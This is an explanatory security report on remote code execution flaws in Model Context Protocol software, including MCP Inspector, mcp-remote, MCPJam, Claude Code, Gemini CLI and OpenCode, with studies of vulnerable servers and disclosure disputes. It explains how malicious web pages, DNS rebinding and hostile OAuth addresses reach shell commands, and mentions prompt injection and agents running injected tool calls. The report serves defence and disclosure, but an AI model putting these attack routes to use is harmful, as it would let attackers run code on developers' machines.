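# Remote code execution flaws in Model Context Protocol tools and servers

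## What is MCP, and how does it give attackers new ways to run code?

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets AI applications use outside tools and data, such as files on a laptop, a company database or a bug tracker. Anthropic introduced it in November 2024 and, according to the Model Context Protocol blog, donated it in 2025 to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body under the Linux Foundation. Developers used to write custom code for every pairing of an application with a tool, but with MCP both sides implement one shared protocol. The main MCP SDKs (the libraries that developers use to build MCP software) are downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to the announcement of the current version, dated 28 July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

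MCP lets a language model's output trigger actions on a computer, so flaws in MCP software can be serious. Since 2025, researchers have found several that let an outsider run programs on someone else's machine. The two best known were in MCP Inspector, a debugging tool, and mcp-remote, which connects local applications to remote servers.

### From a configuration file to a tool call

The host is the AI application a person runs, such as Claude Desktop or a coding agent. An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to the host. Each MCP client runs inside the host and connects to one server, so a host with five servers has five clients.

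The official Model Context Protocol tutorial for local servers connects Claude Desktop to a server that reads and writes files. The user opens a settings file and adds an entry like this one:

```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "filesystem": {
      "command": "npx",
      "args": [
        "-y",
        "@modelcontextprotocol/server-filesystem",
        "/Users/username/Desktop"
      ]
    }
  }
}
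```

The word `filesystem` is only a label. The `command` field names the program to start. Here that is `npx`, which comes with Node.js and can download and run a published package. The `args` field lists the arguments for `npx`: a flag that skips the installation prompt, the package name, and a folder the server may use.

The saved entry takes effect only after the user quits and reopens Claude Desktop. On startup, the host reads the entry and creates an MCP client, which launches `npx` as a new process on the same machine. This local connection method, in which the client starts the server as a program, is called the STDIO transport. MCP specifies that the client writes one message per line to the program's standard input, the channel where command-line programs receive text, and reads replies from its standard output.

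The client then asks the server for a list of its tools. (Versions of MCP before July 2026 required a handshake first, and newer clients use it only with older servers.) Each tool comes with a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema for its arguments, all of which the host passes to the model. Suppose the user asks for a poem, saved to the desktop. The model writes the poem and produces a tool call containing the tool's name and its arguments, here a file path and the text. Claude Desktop asks the user to approve the call. The client then sends it, the server writes the file, and the result goes back to the model.

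The server runs with the user's permissions, so it can do anything to the user's files that the user could. The folder in the entry limits the server only because the server's code enforces it. The approval step is a feature of Claude Desktop, and MCP does not require other hosts to have one. Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, used a language model to classify the code of 1,723 open-source hosts and found that only 37.2% wait for the user's approval before running a tool. They also found that 85.2% keep their list of servers in a file, much as Claude Desktop does.

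A remote server already runs on someone else's machine, so the host connects to a web address instead of starting a program. The Model Context Protocol architecture overview gives the example of Sentry, whose server runs on Sentry's own platform and can serve many clients at once. The current specification, Model Context Protocol (2026), calls this connection method Streamable HTTP. The client sends each message as an ordinary web request to a single address. MCP recommends OAuth, the standard behind most "log in with" buttons, for signing in, but servers don't have to use it.

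### Where outside data can become a command

Remote code execution (RCE) means that an attacker can run code of their choice on someone else's machine from elsewhere. It is among the worst outcomes of a software flaw because the attacker gains access to whatever the compromised program could reach. For a local MCP server, that means the user's files and often their passwords. One common cause of RCE is command injection, in which text meant as data becomes part of a command that the operating system runs.

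Security teams refer to a known vulnerability by its CVE number, a public identifier that scanners also use to find affected software. The MCP Inspector flaw is CVE-2025-49596 and the mcp-remote flaw is CVE-2025-6514. A CVSS score rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. Versions 3.1 and 4.0 of CVSS calculate the score differently, so the same score is not exactly equivalent across versions. Neither version measures how often attackers use the flaw.

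In an MCP connection, outside data can turn into a command in the code of the server's tools, which act on arguments that a model wrote. This can also happen in the software that makes the connection. A client or a proxy (a go-between that relays messages) accepts addresses and requests from elsewhere, and may pass them to the operating system without proper checks. The flaws in MCP Inspector and mcp-remote were of this second kind.

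The configuration is the remaining place where an attacker can run code, because the client starts whatever program the `command` field names. An outsider who can edit that field, or get a user to accept a ready-made entry, doesn't need a coding error. An MCP proposal on client security warned that "one-click" installers could run an entry's command without showing it to the user. Researchers and maintainers disagree about whether the underlying design is a flaw.

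Many attacks on MCP software succeed without deceiving a model, so they would work even if models resisted all prompt injection, meaning hostile instructions hidden in text that a model reads. Malicious addresses that a client passes to the operating system never go through a model, and neither do hostile configuration entries. Anyone who can reach an unprotected remote server may also be able to attack its flawed tools directly, by sending a tool call with their own arguments.

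A tool on a local server is harder to reach, and the attacker usually needs the model to pass the hostile text to it. This may take very little persuasion. In *ToFu*, Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues (2026) simply asked models to repeat a passage formatted as a tool call. All six agent frameworks they tested treated the repeated text as a real call and ran it. *ToFu* concludes that a tool should treat every argument as untrusted, however well the model behaves.

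### Command injection inside a tool

Take an invented tool that counts the words in a document. It has one argument, a file name, and the server leaves the counting to an existing program called `wordcount`. The developer can start that program in either of two ways:

```
run_in_shell("wordcount " + filename)

run_program("wordcount", [filename])
```

The upper line adds the file name to a command and passes the whole string to a shell, the program that interprets typed commands. Some characters separate shell commands, and others tell the shell to run a command and insert its output. As long as the model supplies `report.txt`, the developer gets the intended result. If the argument contains a separator followed by the name of another program, the shell runs both commands with all the server's permissions. The shell is working correctly, but nothing in the string it receives marks which part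 came from the developer and which from the model.

The tool's schema does not protect against a malicious file name, because it only requires the argument to be a string.

The lower line uses no shell. The server asks the operating system to start `wordcount` and passes the file name as a separate item. Separators and similar characters lose their special meaning, so `wordcount` looks for a file whose name includes those characters, fails to find it and reports an error. The developer does not need to list dangerous characters, which helps because such lists tend to miss some.

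Passing arguments separately leaves other problems in place. The file name may still point outside the permitted folder. A program can treat a value that begins with a dash as an option, and some programs have options that run other programs. If the program is a shell or a language interpreter, the argument may still be run as code. The Claude Desktop entry above already keeps the program and its arguments separate, but this does not protect against someone who can choose the program.

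Some tools are designed to run commands. A coding agent, for example, needs a tool such as `run_command` to run tests and build software. If strangers can call that tool, they have RCE. The remedy is to require a login or run the tool in a sandbox (an environment isolated from the rest of the machine), because the code has no injection flaw to fix.

Researchers disagree about when a tool that is meant to run code counts as vulnerable. Ananto and colleagues ran another research system, VIPER-MCP, on the same servers they had tested with their own, and it confirmed 11 exploits. Four were on servers where their own system had reported nothing, and all four involved tools meant to execute whatever code the caller supplies. One of those tools runs scripts in AppleScript, Apple's automation language. Their system had called it successfully more than 2,000 times without raising an alert, because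 the tool's argument is supposed to be a script. Yet one of their own command-injection findings is in a server called `mcp-server-commands`, whose name suggests a similar purpose.

### How common are flaws in servers?

Reports of 253 vulnerabilities in 118 MCP servers circulated in October 2026. The figures come from *ToFu*, and only three of the 253 vulnerabilities are command injection as described above.

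ToFu is a fuzzer, a program that tests other software by sending it hostile inputs. It uses each tool's description to work out what an argument stands for (a path, a web address, a command), sends suitable hostile values for 60 seconds, and checks whether the tool does something it should not or accepts something it should refuse. From a catalogue of 13,875 records, Ananto and colleagues kept Python or JavaScript projects with at least ten stars on GitHub and ended up with 273 servers on which at least one tool call succeeded. The fuzzer reported 508 candidate bugs. The researchers reviewed them by hand, rejecting 103 as not vulnerable and merging 152 duplicates. The rest divide as follows.

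| Type of flaw | Bugs | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reflected output | 115 | The tool returns hostile text without neutralising it |
| Path traversal | 64 | The tool reaches files outside its permitted folder |
| Log injection | 58 | An argument plants false lines in a log |
| Server-side request forgery | 7 | The server contacts an address it should refuse, such as one on a private network |
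| Data exfiltration | 5 | Data leaves through a tool that should not send it |
| Command injection | 3 | An argument becomes part of an operating-system command |
| Leftover temporary file | 1 | The tool fails to clean up after itself |

Path traversal can also end in RCE if an attacker overwrites a file that the machine later runs, but the count does not separate tools that write files from tools that only read them. Most of the other entries don't come close to letting an attacker run code.

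The fuzzer could have missed many command injections, because it can watch a server start other programs only if the server is written in Python, and servers that needed an account or an outside service often dropped out of the test. But when Ananto and colleagues repeated the test with every check switched on for every tool, they found 13 real bugs that the normal procedure had missed, and none was command injection.

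In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) tested live MCP servers on the public internet. Four scans in July 2026 confirmed 640 servers, and Padilla probed 414 with hostile arguments and malformed messages. After a manual check, Padilla reported 68 vulnerabilities to GitHub. The paper does not break these down by type, so the number that allow RCE is unknown. The three it describes in detail are a database query injection, a server-side request forgery and a prompt template injection. The automated tests flagged 38 servers for "command injection", but that category includes database queries, and Padilla advises treating such counts as estimates.

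Padilla also counted 687 tool instances across the 640 servers that exposed shell execution without access controls. Padilla based the count on tool names and descriptions, such as `run_command`, so it measures what servers advertise. It does not show how many of these tools contain a bug or run inside a sandbox. But if such a tool runs on an ordinary machine with no login, a stranger can use it to run commands without exploiting a vulnerability.

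Of the servers Padilla audited, 91.8% lacked OAuth, but some of those require an API key or another credential. Padilla counted the servers that let anyone call their tools in only one scan, and found 106 out of 464. The study is also limited because a single researcher did the manual checks and local STDIO servers could not be reached. In addition, 41.6% of the servers in the third scan were gone three days later, which makes it hard to say what a typical server is.

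*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) has the largest sample but the weakest evidence about any one server. Kraishan searched the source code of 14,353 of the 21,643 servers in an August 2026 snapshot of the official MCP registry for suspicious patterns. Patterns for command or code injection matched in 152 servers, or 1.06%. Kraishan did not run any of the servers, so these matches are not verified exploits. Kraishan read 42 of the matches and judged only 7 to be real flaws. Correcting for false matches lowers the estimate to 0.18%, or about 25 servers, with a plausible range of 0.09% to 0.32%. The search covered at most 40 files per project, so it may have missed flaws in large projects.

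The three studies report different vulnerability rates, which is unsurprising because their samples differ. Ananto and colleagues picked projects with some following, whereas the median server in Kraishan's census has one star. Kraishan suspects that differences between detectors also explain part of the spread among earlier results, such as the 7.2% vulnerability rate that Hasan and colleagues reported for 1,899 servers. Results for command injection are more consistent, with the two studies that checked it by hand both finding it in around 1% of servers or less. It is much less common than problems such as servers open to the network without a login, which Kraishan estimates at 6.83%. But a low rate among thousands of mostly obscure servers is a poor guide to the danger from one flaw in a widely installed program, such as MCP Inspector or mcp-remote.

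## How could a web page run commands through MCP Inspector?

MCP Inspector is the official tool for testing and debugging MCP servers. It had over 38,000 downloads a week when the security company Tenable wrote about it in 2025. Inspector consists of an interface that opens in the browser and a proxy that connects the interface to the server under test. Both parts normally run on the developer's machine.

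The interface is a web page, so it cannot start programs itself. To test a local server, it sends the proxy a web request containing a program's name and arguments. The proxy starts the program and communicates with it over the STDIO transport, much as Claude Desktop does with a program listed in its settings file.

Some developers ran Inspector without asking for it by name. The quickstart guide for Anthropic's Python SDK encouraged them to use the command `mcp dev`, which launched both parts of Inspector by default. Avi Lumelsky, a researcher at Oligo Security, explained this in *Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector* (2025), the best-known account of the flaw.

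Before version 0.14.1, the proxy started whatever program a request named, without checking who sent the request or requiring a password or token. Tenable confirmed this with a harmless command that waits for ten seconds. The official record classifies the flaw as missing authentication. Tenable calls it command injection, but an attacker did not have to insert data into a command, because requests were supposed to name a program.

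### From a web page to a command

Suppose a developer runs `mcp dev` and, with Inspector still running, opens a blog post on a site that an attacker controls. The browser runs the page's JavaScript automatically, so the developer doesn't have to do anything beyond visiting the page. The script sends a request to the proxy's usual port on the developer's machine, naming a program the attacker chose. The proxy handles this like any request from its own interface and starts the program with the developer's permissions.

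Browsers' same-origin policy normally stops a web page from reading replies from a different origin, meaning a different combination of protocol, domain name and port. But browsers still let the page send requests to almost any server. Lumelsky (2024), in *0.0.0.0 Day*, traced complaints about this back to 2006, when a Firefox user reported that public websites had attacked his router. The attack on Inspector doesn't depend on the reply, because the program has already started by the time the browser withholds it.

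Before sending some requests, a browser checks whether the receiving server accepts requests from the page's origin. This check gave no protection because Inspector's proxy accepted every origin.

Google had tried to close the gap in Chrome with Private Network Access, a set of rules meant to stop public websites from contacting private addresses. These include 127.0.0.1, or localhost, the address a computer uses to reach itself. The rules' list of private addresses left out 0.0.0.0. Internet standards do not allow 0.0.0.0 as a destination, but macOS and Linux deliver such requests to the local machine. Lumelsky set up a test server that listened only on 127.0.0.1 and reached it from a public website through 0.0.0.0. Windows did not have this problem.

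Oligo reported the problem to browser makers in April 2024. Apple blocked 0.0.0.0 in WebKit, Safari's engine, and Google planned to finish blocking it by Chrome 133. In June 2025 Lumelsky still described the problem as unpatched in Chromium (the open-source base of Chrome) and Firefox, and used 0.0.0.0 to demonstrate the attack on Inspector. But attackers may not have needed that address, because Tenable's example of a hostile page contacted 127.0.0.1 directly. Google had paused its work on Private Network Access, and Firefox had never restricted these requests.

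Lumelsky and Tenable also described a second route, DNS rebinding. DNS is the system that translates domain names into numeric addresses, and whoever owns a domain controls its translation. Van Ieperen (2026), in *Local Network Access Standard*, a master's thesis that cites Inspector as an example, explains the steps:

1. The victim opens the attacker's page. The domain name leads to the attacker's server, and the DNS reply tells the browser to remember that address only briefly.
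2. The script on the page waits until the address has expired, then sends another request to the same domain name.
3. This time the attacker's DNS server answers with a local address, such as 127.0.0.1, so the request goes to the victim's own machine.

The protocol, hostname and port have not changed, so the browser treats the local service as part of the attacker's site. The script can then read the replies as well as send requests. According to Tenable, success depends on the victim's browser and operating system.

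### Attacks straight over the network

Some attackers did not need a web page, because the proxy listened on all of the machine's network interfaces. Anyone on the same network could send the request directly, and so could anyone on the internet if the machine was reachable from there. Developers had little reason to suspect this, because on startup Inspector displayed a localhost address for its web interface and only a port number for the proxy.

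Lumelsky found copies of Inspector exposed to the internet but did not say how many. Inspector's replies have a distinctive pattern, which makes exposed copies easier for attackers to find.

### Who found the flaw, and what did the fix change?

The advisory reproduced in GitLab's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025) officially credits Rémy Marot of Tenable. According to Tenable's *Anthropic MCP Inspector Remote Code Execution*, Tenable first contacted Anthropic on 6 March 2025. The two companies spent almost three weeks discussing which disclosure policy would apply before Tenable sent the details on 26 March.

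Oligo reported the flaw on 18 April, including the attack from a public website. Anthropic replied that another researcher had reported it on 26 March, which matches Tenable's date. So Tenable reported it first, although Oligo's article became better known. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) entry, *CVE-2025-49596 Detail* (2025), may have contributed to this, since it links to Oligo's article but not to Tenable's.

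Anthropic confirmed the fix in version 0.14.1 on 13 June, 79 days after receiving the details. GitHub rated the flaw 9.4 under CVSS 4.0, while GitLab lists a CVSS 3.1 score of 9.6.

With the fix, the proxy creates a random session token each time it starts and requires that token with every request. It listens only on localhost by default, and it checks the Origin header, in which a browser identifies the site that a request came from. Lumelsky writes that the fix also checks the Host header, which contains the name the request was addressed to. After DNS rebinding, that name is still the attacker's domain. The MCP Inspector documentation mentions only the Origin check.

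| Route | Session token | Listening only on localhost | Origin and host checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request over the network | Blocks it | Blocks it | No protection, since an attacker's own program can send any header |
| Hostile page contacting 127.0.0.1 or 0.0.0.0 | Blocks it | No protection | Meant to block it |
| DNS rebinding | Blocks it | No protection | Meant to block it |

The token covers every route because neither a stranger on the network nor a hostile page has it. It is also more dependable than the origin check, because browsers leave the Origin header out of some simple requests. Lumelsky, however, considers the origin check sufficient against attacks from public websites. The other changes still matter if a developer turns the token off, which Inspector allows through the `DANGEROUSLY_OMIT_AUTH` setting.

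These protections depend on Inspector's own page being safe. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@modelcontextprotocol/inspector package* lists a later flaw that let a hostile server insert a script into that page if a developer connected Inspector to the server. The script could then run commands through the proxy. Version 0.16.6 fixed the flaw.

### Was the earlier warning enough?

Before the fix, Inspector's documentation included a warning not to expose the proxy to untrusted networks, because the proxy could start local programs. By that standard, a developer who ran Inspector on a public network had ignored the instructions.

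But the warning was hard to follow because, by default, running `mcp dev` on a shared network exposed the proxy. The warning also did not mention hostile web pages, which could attack a developer even on a trustworthy home network. Lumelsky criticises open-source projects that rely on such disclaimers, because they leave security to users and assume that users read the documentation.

The safe default adds very little work for developers, who only have to open a link that Inspector prints with the token already filled in. Jupyter Notebook, a popular programming tool that runs in the browser, already used a similar token. Developers who need network access can still enable it, but they now have to do so deliberately.

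### Has anyone exploited it?

Attack code is public, but the evidence of real attacks is weak. Wiz's *CVE-2025-49596* describes exploitation as "confirmed in the wild" and cites Docker's *MCP Horror Stories*. However, Wiz also calls Docker's account a "scenario" and names no victim or incident. This evidence supports the claim that the attack is practical, which Tenable and Oligo had already demonstrated, but it does not confirm that criminals have used it.

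### What browsers now do about local addresses

Browser makers have since adopted a different approach, Local Network Access. When a public website tries to contact the user's own machine or another device on the local network, the browser asks the user for permission. The draft standard, WICG's *Local Network Access*, treats 0.0.0.0 as an address of the user's own machine. To counter DNS rebinding, it requires browsers to check the IP address of every new connection, whatever the domain name.

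Chrome introduced the prompt in version 142 and Microsoft's Edge followed in version 143, according to Esri's *What to know about new permission prompt for Google Chrome 142* (2025). Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026) describes a later, gradual rollout in Firefox, on desktop computers from version 151 to 153 and then on Android. CyberInsider reports that the protection is on by default for desktop users in Firefox 153, which came out in July 2026. Safari's engine still blocks 0.0.0.0, but its developers had not completed the wider protection by August 2026, when the task that Reno (2023) opened, *Implement Local Network Access*, was still marked "new".

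Van Ieperen tested Chromium's version and found that a request to 0.0.0.0 now triggers the prompt. Van Ieperen also judged the protection effective against traditional DNS rebinding, but mentioned and did not test a newly published variant that reportedly gets around it by opening a new window.

The prompt also depends on users making the right choice. Ordinary websites contact local addresses too, for example to detect bots or because developers forgot to remove test code, and van Ieperen warns that people may get used to clicking "Allow". Some users have good reason to click it. When Chrome 142 arrived in late October 2025, Northwestern University told its users in *Duo Desktop* to allow the request because their login software needed it. A developer who allows a hostile site's request is relying on Inspector's own protections. WICG warns makers of local software that they remain responsible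 for defending it even if every browser adopts the standard.

### The same mistake in MCPJam inspector

A browser prompt doesn't stop an attacker who contacts a service directly over the network. MCPJam inspector, a separate tool for developing MCP servers, was open to this kind of attack. Its flaw became public on 16 January 2026, seven months after Anthropic fixed the official Inspector.

MCPJam inspector listened on 0.0.0.0 by default, which means all network interfaces, so other computers could reach it. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-3321 · Unknown · Mcpjam Inspector* (2026), its function for connecting to an MCP server took a program name and arguments from the request without any security checks. An attacker could therefore run commands with a single web request, without the user visiting a page or clicking a link. The flaw, CVE-2026-23744, affects versions up to 1.4.2,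 and version 1.4.3 fixes it.

The advisory in GitLab's *CVE-2026-23744* (2026) calls this flaw more severe than the one in MCP Inspector because the earlier attack required tricking a user into clicking a malicious link. This flaw scores 9.8 under CVSS 3.1, and the MCP Inspector flaw scores 9.6. But the difference is smaller than the advisory suggests, because Tenable had shown that attackers could also reach the official Inspector directly over the network, with no action by the user. On the day this flaw became public, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, listed only proof-of-concept exploitation, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-23744* (2026).

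## How could a malicious server take over the computer connecting to it?

mcp-remote lets a host that supports only local servers use a remote one. The host starts mcp-remote as if it were a local server, and mcp-remote relays messages to the remote server over the web and handles the sign-in. In early 2025 most MCP clients supported only the STDIO transport, and the rest could not yet complete the OAuth sign-in, as its developer Maddern (2025) explained in the project's documentation.

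Maddern meant mcp-remote to be temporary and told users to remove it once their client could connect directly. JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) reports that Cursor, Windsurf and the paid version of Claude Desktop could do so by July 2025. But many people still use it. DepScope's *mcp-remote* lists 309,453 downloads a week, even though the project's repository last changed in February 2026, according to Zuplo's *mcp remote*.

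Researcher Or Peles of the software company JFrog discovered CVE-2025-6514, which let a remote server run commands on the computer that connected to it. Unlike in the MCP Inspector attack, the victim's computer started the connection, and the server sent the attack in its reply.

### From a sign-in request to a PowerShell command

Suppose a user adds a settings entry that starts mcp-remote with the address of an attacker's server. The attack begins when the host reads that entry:

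1. The host starts mcp-remote, which contacts the remote server.
2. The server replies that the user must sign in.
3. mcp-remote requests the server's OAuth details. These include the authorization endpoint, the web address that the client opens so the user can log in. An honest server gives the address of its login page, but the attacker's server gives an address with a command inside it.
4. mcp-remote registers with the server, as OAuth clients often do, and adds some standard sign-in parameters to the address.
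5. mcp-remote passes the address to `open`, a widely used JavaScript package that opens web addresses in the user's browser.
6. On Windows, `open` puts the address into a command for PowerShell, one of the system's shells, and runs it.

PowerShell looks for expressions between double quotation marks, runs them and inserts the results into the text. It therefore ran the attacker's command while working out which address to open. The `open` package encoded the whole command before passing it to PowerShell, but this gave no protection because PowerShell decoded it before running it.

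The user did not have to enter a password or approve a tool call.

The official MCP SDK first parsed the address as a URL, a step that normally rejects or encodes spaces. Without spaces, JFrog's researchers could start a program but could not give it arguments. They then found a form of address that kept the spaces, which gave them full control over the command.

On macOS and Linux, `open` passes the address to the system's own opener without using a shell, so expressions inside it have no effect. However, an address can point to a file instead of a website, and the opener may run that file if it is a program. JFrog found that an attacker could start programs this way but had only limited control over their arguments, and thought full command execution might be possible with further research.

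The flaw affects versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15. JFrog scored it 9.6 under CVSS 3.1, level with the MCP Inspector flaw.

### Attacks from a server or from the local network

The simplest way to carry out the attack is to run a hostile server and persuade people to connect to it. An attacker could also hijack a server that people already use.

JFrog also described an attack in which the server is legitimate but the user connects to it over unencrypted HTTP. An attacker on the same local network can then intercept the traffic and substitute a different authorization endpoint. This works even if the real server doesn't use OAuth, because the attacker can fake the sign-in request too. JFrog considered this likely on local networks, where people are more inclined to trust a server and skip encryption.

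HTTPS stops an attacker on the network from altering the server's replies, but it doesn't help if the server itself is hostile. A later fork of mcp-remote, whose code Glama hosts, refuses unencrypted connections to other machines unless the user adds a flag to allow them.

### The fix, and the 437,000 downloads

Glen Maddern fixed the flaw in version 0.1.16. mcpowered's *mcp remote* dates that release to 17 June 2025, about three weeks before JFrog published its findings on 9 July.

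On 26 June a separate package for cleaning web addresses appeared under Maddern's account, according to DepScope's *strict-url-sanitise*. It accepts only HTTP and HTTPS addresses, rejects invalid hostnames, and replaces special characters in the rest of the address with codes that a shell does not interpret. According to the documentation in UNPKG's *strict-url-sanitise*, the package may reject some valid addresses because Maddern preferred to start strict and relax the rules later. Version 0.1.38 of mcp-remote, the latest release, depends on both this package and `open`, which suggests that mcp-remote still opens the browser the same way but cleans the address first.

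Many reports of the flaw mention 437,000 downloads. This is not a count of victims or even users, because one developer can download a package many times and automated systems add more downloads. Docker nevertheless took the figure to mean that the flaw had affected hundreds of thousands of environments. People who had a vulnerable version were safe from the flaw if they connected only to non-malicious servers over HTTPS.

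JFrog did not report any victims. The CVE Program's *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025) includes a CISA assessment that lists no known exploitation, but CISA made it within half an hour of the record's publication, so it is weak evidence about what happened later.

### A known risk in the `open` package

This attack keeps recurring because desktop and command-line programs have to open a browser to complete an OAuth sign-in. Obsidian Security's *From well-known to Well-Pwned* notes that many programming languages have a generally safe standard function for this, such as Python's `webbrowser`. mcp-remote instead used a third-party package with a history of command injection.

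Versions of `open` before 6.0.0 did not properly escape web addresses before putting them into a command, according to Snyk's *Arbitrary Command Injection Affecting open package* (2018). Escaping means marking special characters so that a shell treats them as ordinary text. In August 2020, tim-stasse and Sorhus changed the package to use PowerShell on Windows to make it more reliable (*Use PowerShell on Windows for improved reliability*).

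A month later, GitHub Security Lab's *GHSL-2020-145* (2020) reported a similar flaw in another package, Opener. Although running programs was part of Opener's purpose, the lab considered it a security issue if a crafted web address could run any command instead of opening a browser.

In 2023 the GitHub user tripodsan reported the same problem in `open` on Windows and asked for better escaping, in *OS command injection on windows when opening urls*. Sindre Sorhus, who maintains the package, pointed to its documentation, where the package comes with no security guarantees and developers are responsible for cleaning untrusted input. He considered it almost impossible to make the package entirely secure but said he would accept improvements to the escaping.

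The risk was therefore public two years before JFrog reported the mcp-remote flaw. Sorhus's warning could protect users only if developers read it and realised that it applied to them. Developers working with MCP could easily miss this, because a login address looks like an internal part of the application even though an unknown server can supply it.

### The same attack on Claude Code and Gemini CLI

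Veria Labs' *From MCP to Shell* (September 2025) showed that two popular coding agents had similar flaws. Anthropic's Claude Code checked that an authorization endpoint began with `http://` or `https://`. But on Windows, version 1.0.53 then put the address into a command for cmd.exe, an older Windows shell. A separator character in the address was enough to make the shell start a second program.

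Version 1.0.54 used PowerShell instead, and Veria Labs adapted its attack to work there too. Anthropic eventually stopped using a shell and passed the address as a separate argument to a Windows system program, the same fix as in the `wordcount` example. Because Claude Code also kept its earlier check on addresses, Veria Labs considered the problem completely solved. Anthropic paid the researchers $3,700, although the bug bounty platform HackerOne had closed their report as a duplicate.

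Google's Gemini CLI passed the address to the `open` package, so the PowerShell attack on Claude Code worked on it unchanged. Google replaced the package with its own code, which still used PowerShell but escaped single quotation marks in the address. Veria Labs said that this worked but was not very robust. Because the code still uses a shell, users are safe only if Google escaped every character that could enable an attack. Qwen Code, a coding agent based on Gemini CLI, inherited the flaw, and its developers patched it soon after Google did.

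Veria Labs also tested software that runs in the browser, where an attacker can supply an address that contains JavaScript. In applications built with Cloudflare's `use-mcp` library, the script ran in the application's own page and could take over the user's account on that site. ChatGPT opened authorization endpoints in almost the same way, but OpenAI restricted which scripts its pages could run, which blocked the attack.

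Anthropic then changed the official TypeScript SDK to reject dangerous types of address, including those that contain JavaScript. Veria Labs called this the most impactful fix because many tools use the SDK, including MCP Inspector. However, an attacker could still put a shell command in an ordinary web address, so any client that passed such an address to a shell unsafely still had to fix its own code.

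### Why didn't an HTTPS check protect OpenCode?

OpenCode, an open-source coding agent with more than 218,000 stars on GitHub, had almost the same flaw as mcp-remote over a year later. Pillar Security found the flaw and published its findings on 19 October 2026. It affected versions 1.0.137 to 1.18.32 on Windows and on Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL), which runs Linux programs inside Windows. WSL users were at risk because `open` uses PowerShell there when it can, according to its documentation on Socket.

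The attack on OpenCode worked only if the developer started signing in to the hostile server. Adding the server or opening a session was not enough, according to The Hacker News' *OpenCode Flaw Lets Malicious MCP Servers Execute Code During Sign-In* (2026). This made the flaw somewhat harder to exploit than the one in mcp-remote, where sign-in began automatically.

Pillar proposed a severity score of 9.8. If that is a CVSS 3.1 score, it is too high, because version 3.1 gives at most 9.6 to a flaw that requires user action. JFrog's score for mcp-remote was already at that limit.

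The usual advice to accept only HTTP or HTTPS addresses would not have protected OpenCode's users, because the attacker could put the command in the later part of a normal HTTPS address. The `https://` at the start makes the browser use an encrypted connection, but the remaining characters can still be unsafe to put in a PowerShell command.

A client needs to guard against this kind of address as well as one that points to a program file, and no single defence here stops both:

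| Defence | Address of a program file | Web address containing a command |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only HTTP and HTTPS addresses | Blocks it | No protection |
| Escape the address correctly for the shell | No protection | Blocks it |
| Open the browser without a shell | No protection | Blocks it |

OpenCode's developers added the check on addresses, but they fixed the vulnerability by updating the `open` package. Version 11 had already fixed the problem reported in 2023, but OpenCode was still using an older release. *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* (Poireault, 2026) reported that Pillar recommended developers keep untrusted addresses out of shell commands altogether.

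A sign-in can be unsafe even when the browser is opened safely. Earlier in 2026, *opencode oauth xss rce*, by rucnyz, described a different flaw, in the page that OpenCode displays when a sign-in fails. A hostile server could supply an error message containing a script, and OpenCode inserted the message into the page without neutralising it. The script could then run commands through OpenCode's local interface, unless the user had protected that interface with a password. The flaw was still unpatched on 19 March 2026.

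### Should OpenCode have announced its fix?

Pillar reported the browser-launching flaw privately on 29 August 2026. Anomaly, the company behind OpenCode, fixed it on 28 September in version 1.18.33 but did not request a CVE or publish an advisory. It labelled the code change a refactor, meaning a reorganisation of existing code, and did not mention security in the release notes. When Pillar asked it to reconsider, Anomaly replied that malicious MCP servers were outside its threat model, the set of attacks it tries to defend against.

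Anomaly's security policy says that MCP servers that users configure are "outside our trust boundary". In other words, OpenCode assumes these servers are safe, and users are responsible for choosing them.

This position makes sense for local servers. A hostile local server already has the user's permissions, so it doesn't need to attack the sign-in. Even a remote server can heavily influence a coding agent by putting prompt injections in its tools' results. Anomaly also doesn't dismiss every code-execution flaw, and it published advisories for others in 2026, including one it fixed in August. A flaw that let any website run commands through OpenCode has its own CVE (Strobes, *CVE 2026 22812*). Users had not chosen to trust those websites, so treating that case differently is consistent with Anomaly's policy.

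But the policy is much less convincing for remote servers. Maddern's documentation presented them as a way to share tools without running code on users' laptops. Someone who adds a remote server agrees to send it requests and use its answers, but doesn't expect to let its operator run programs on their computer. Hostile tool results are also dangerous, but unlike the sign-in attack, they have to influence a model and may have to pass an approval step.

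Users also can't fully vet a server in advance, because an attacker may later take over a server they trust or acquire its domain name. The Hacker News noted that a hijacked server could supply the same malicious address. The attacker could also reject existing logins, giving developers a reason to sign in again.

Other maintainers treated this kind of flaw as their responsibility. The mcp-remote flaw received a CVE even though exploiting it also required a connection to a hostile server or an unsafe network. Anthropic paid for the report on Claude Code, and Google changed Gemini CLI.

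Pillar's strongest argument is that users needed to be told about the flaw, and it holds even if Anomaly's trust boundary is reasonable. Without a CVE or advisory, security scanners and dependency alerts do not flag the vulnerable versions of OpenCode, so companies that rely on these tools may not know they need to update. Keeping quiet could make sense while a fix is being prepared, but OpenCode is open source, so attackers could study the fix once it was public, while most users had no sign that it was urgent. An advisory could have explained that the flaw affected only Windows and WSL users, and only when they signed in to a hostile server. Instead, users have to check for themselves that they have version 1.18.33 or later.

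## Is it a flaw that MCP starts whatever program its configuration names?

The official MCP SDKs are built on the assumption that a local server's configuration is safe, much as Anomaly assumed that the servers its users configure are safe. When a client built with one of these SDKs uses the STDIO transport, it starts whatever program the configuration names. In April 2026, OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* called this a critical vulnerability at the core of MCP. OX, which sells software security tools, had asked Anthropic to change the design. Anthropic declined, calling the behaviour "expected".

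### The program runs before the client can check it

The SDKs do not check that a program is an MCP server before starting it. If an entry names a program that deletes files, the client starts it and reports an error when it gets no valid MCP reply, but the files are already gone. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post that sides with OX, lists all ten official SDKs as affected.

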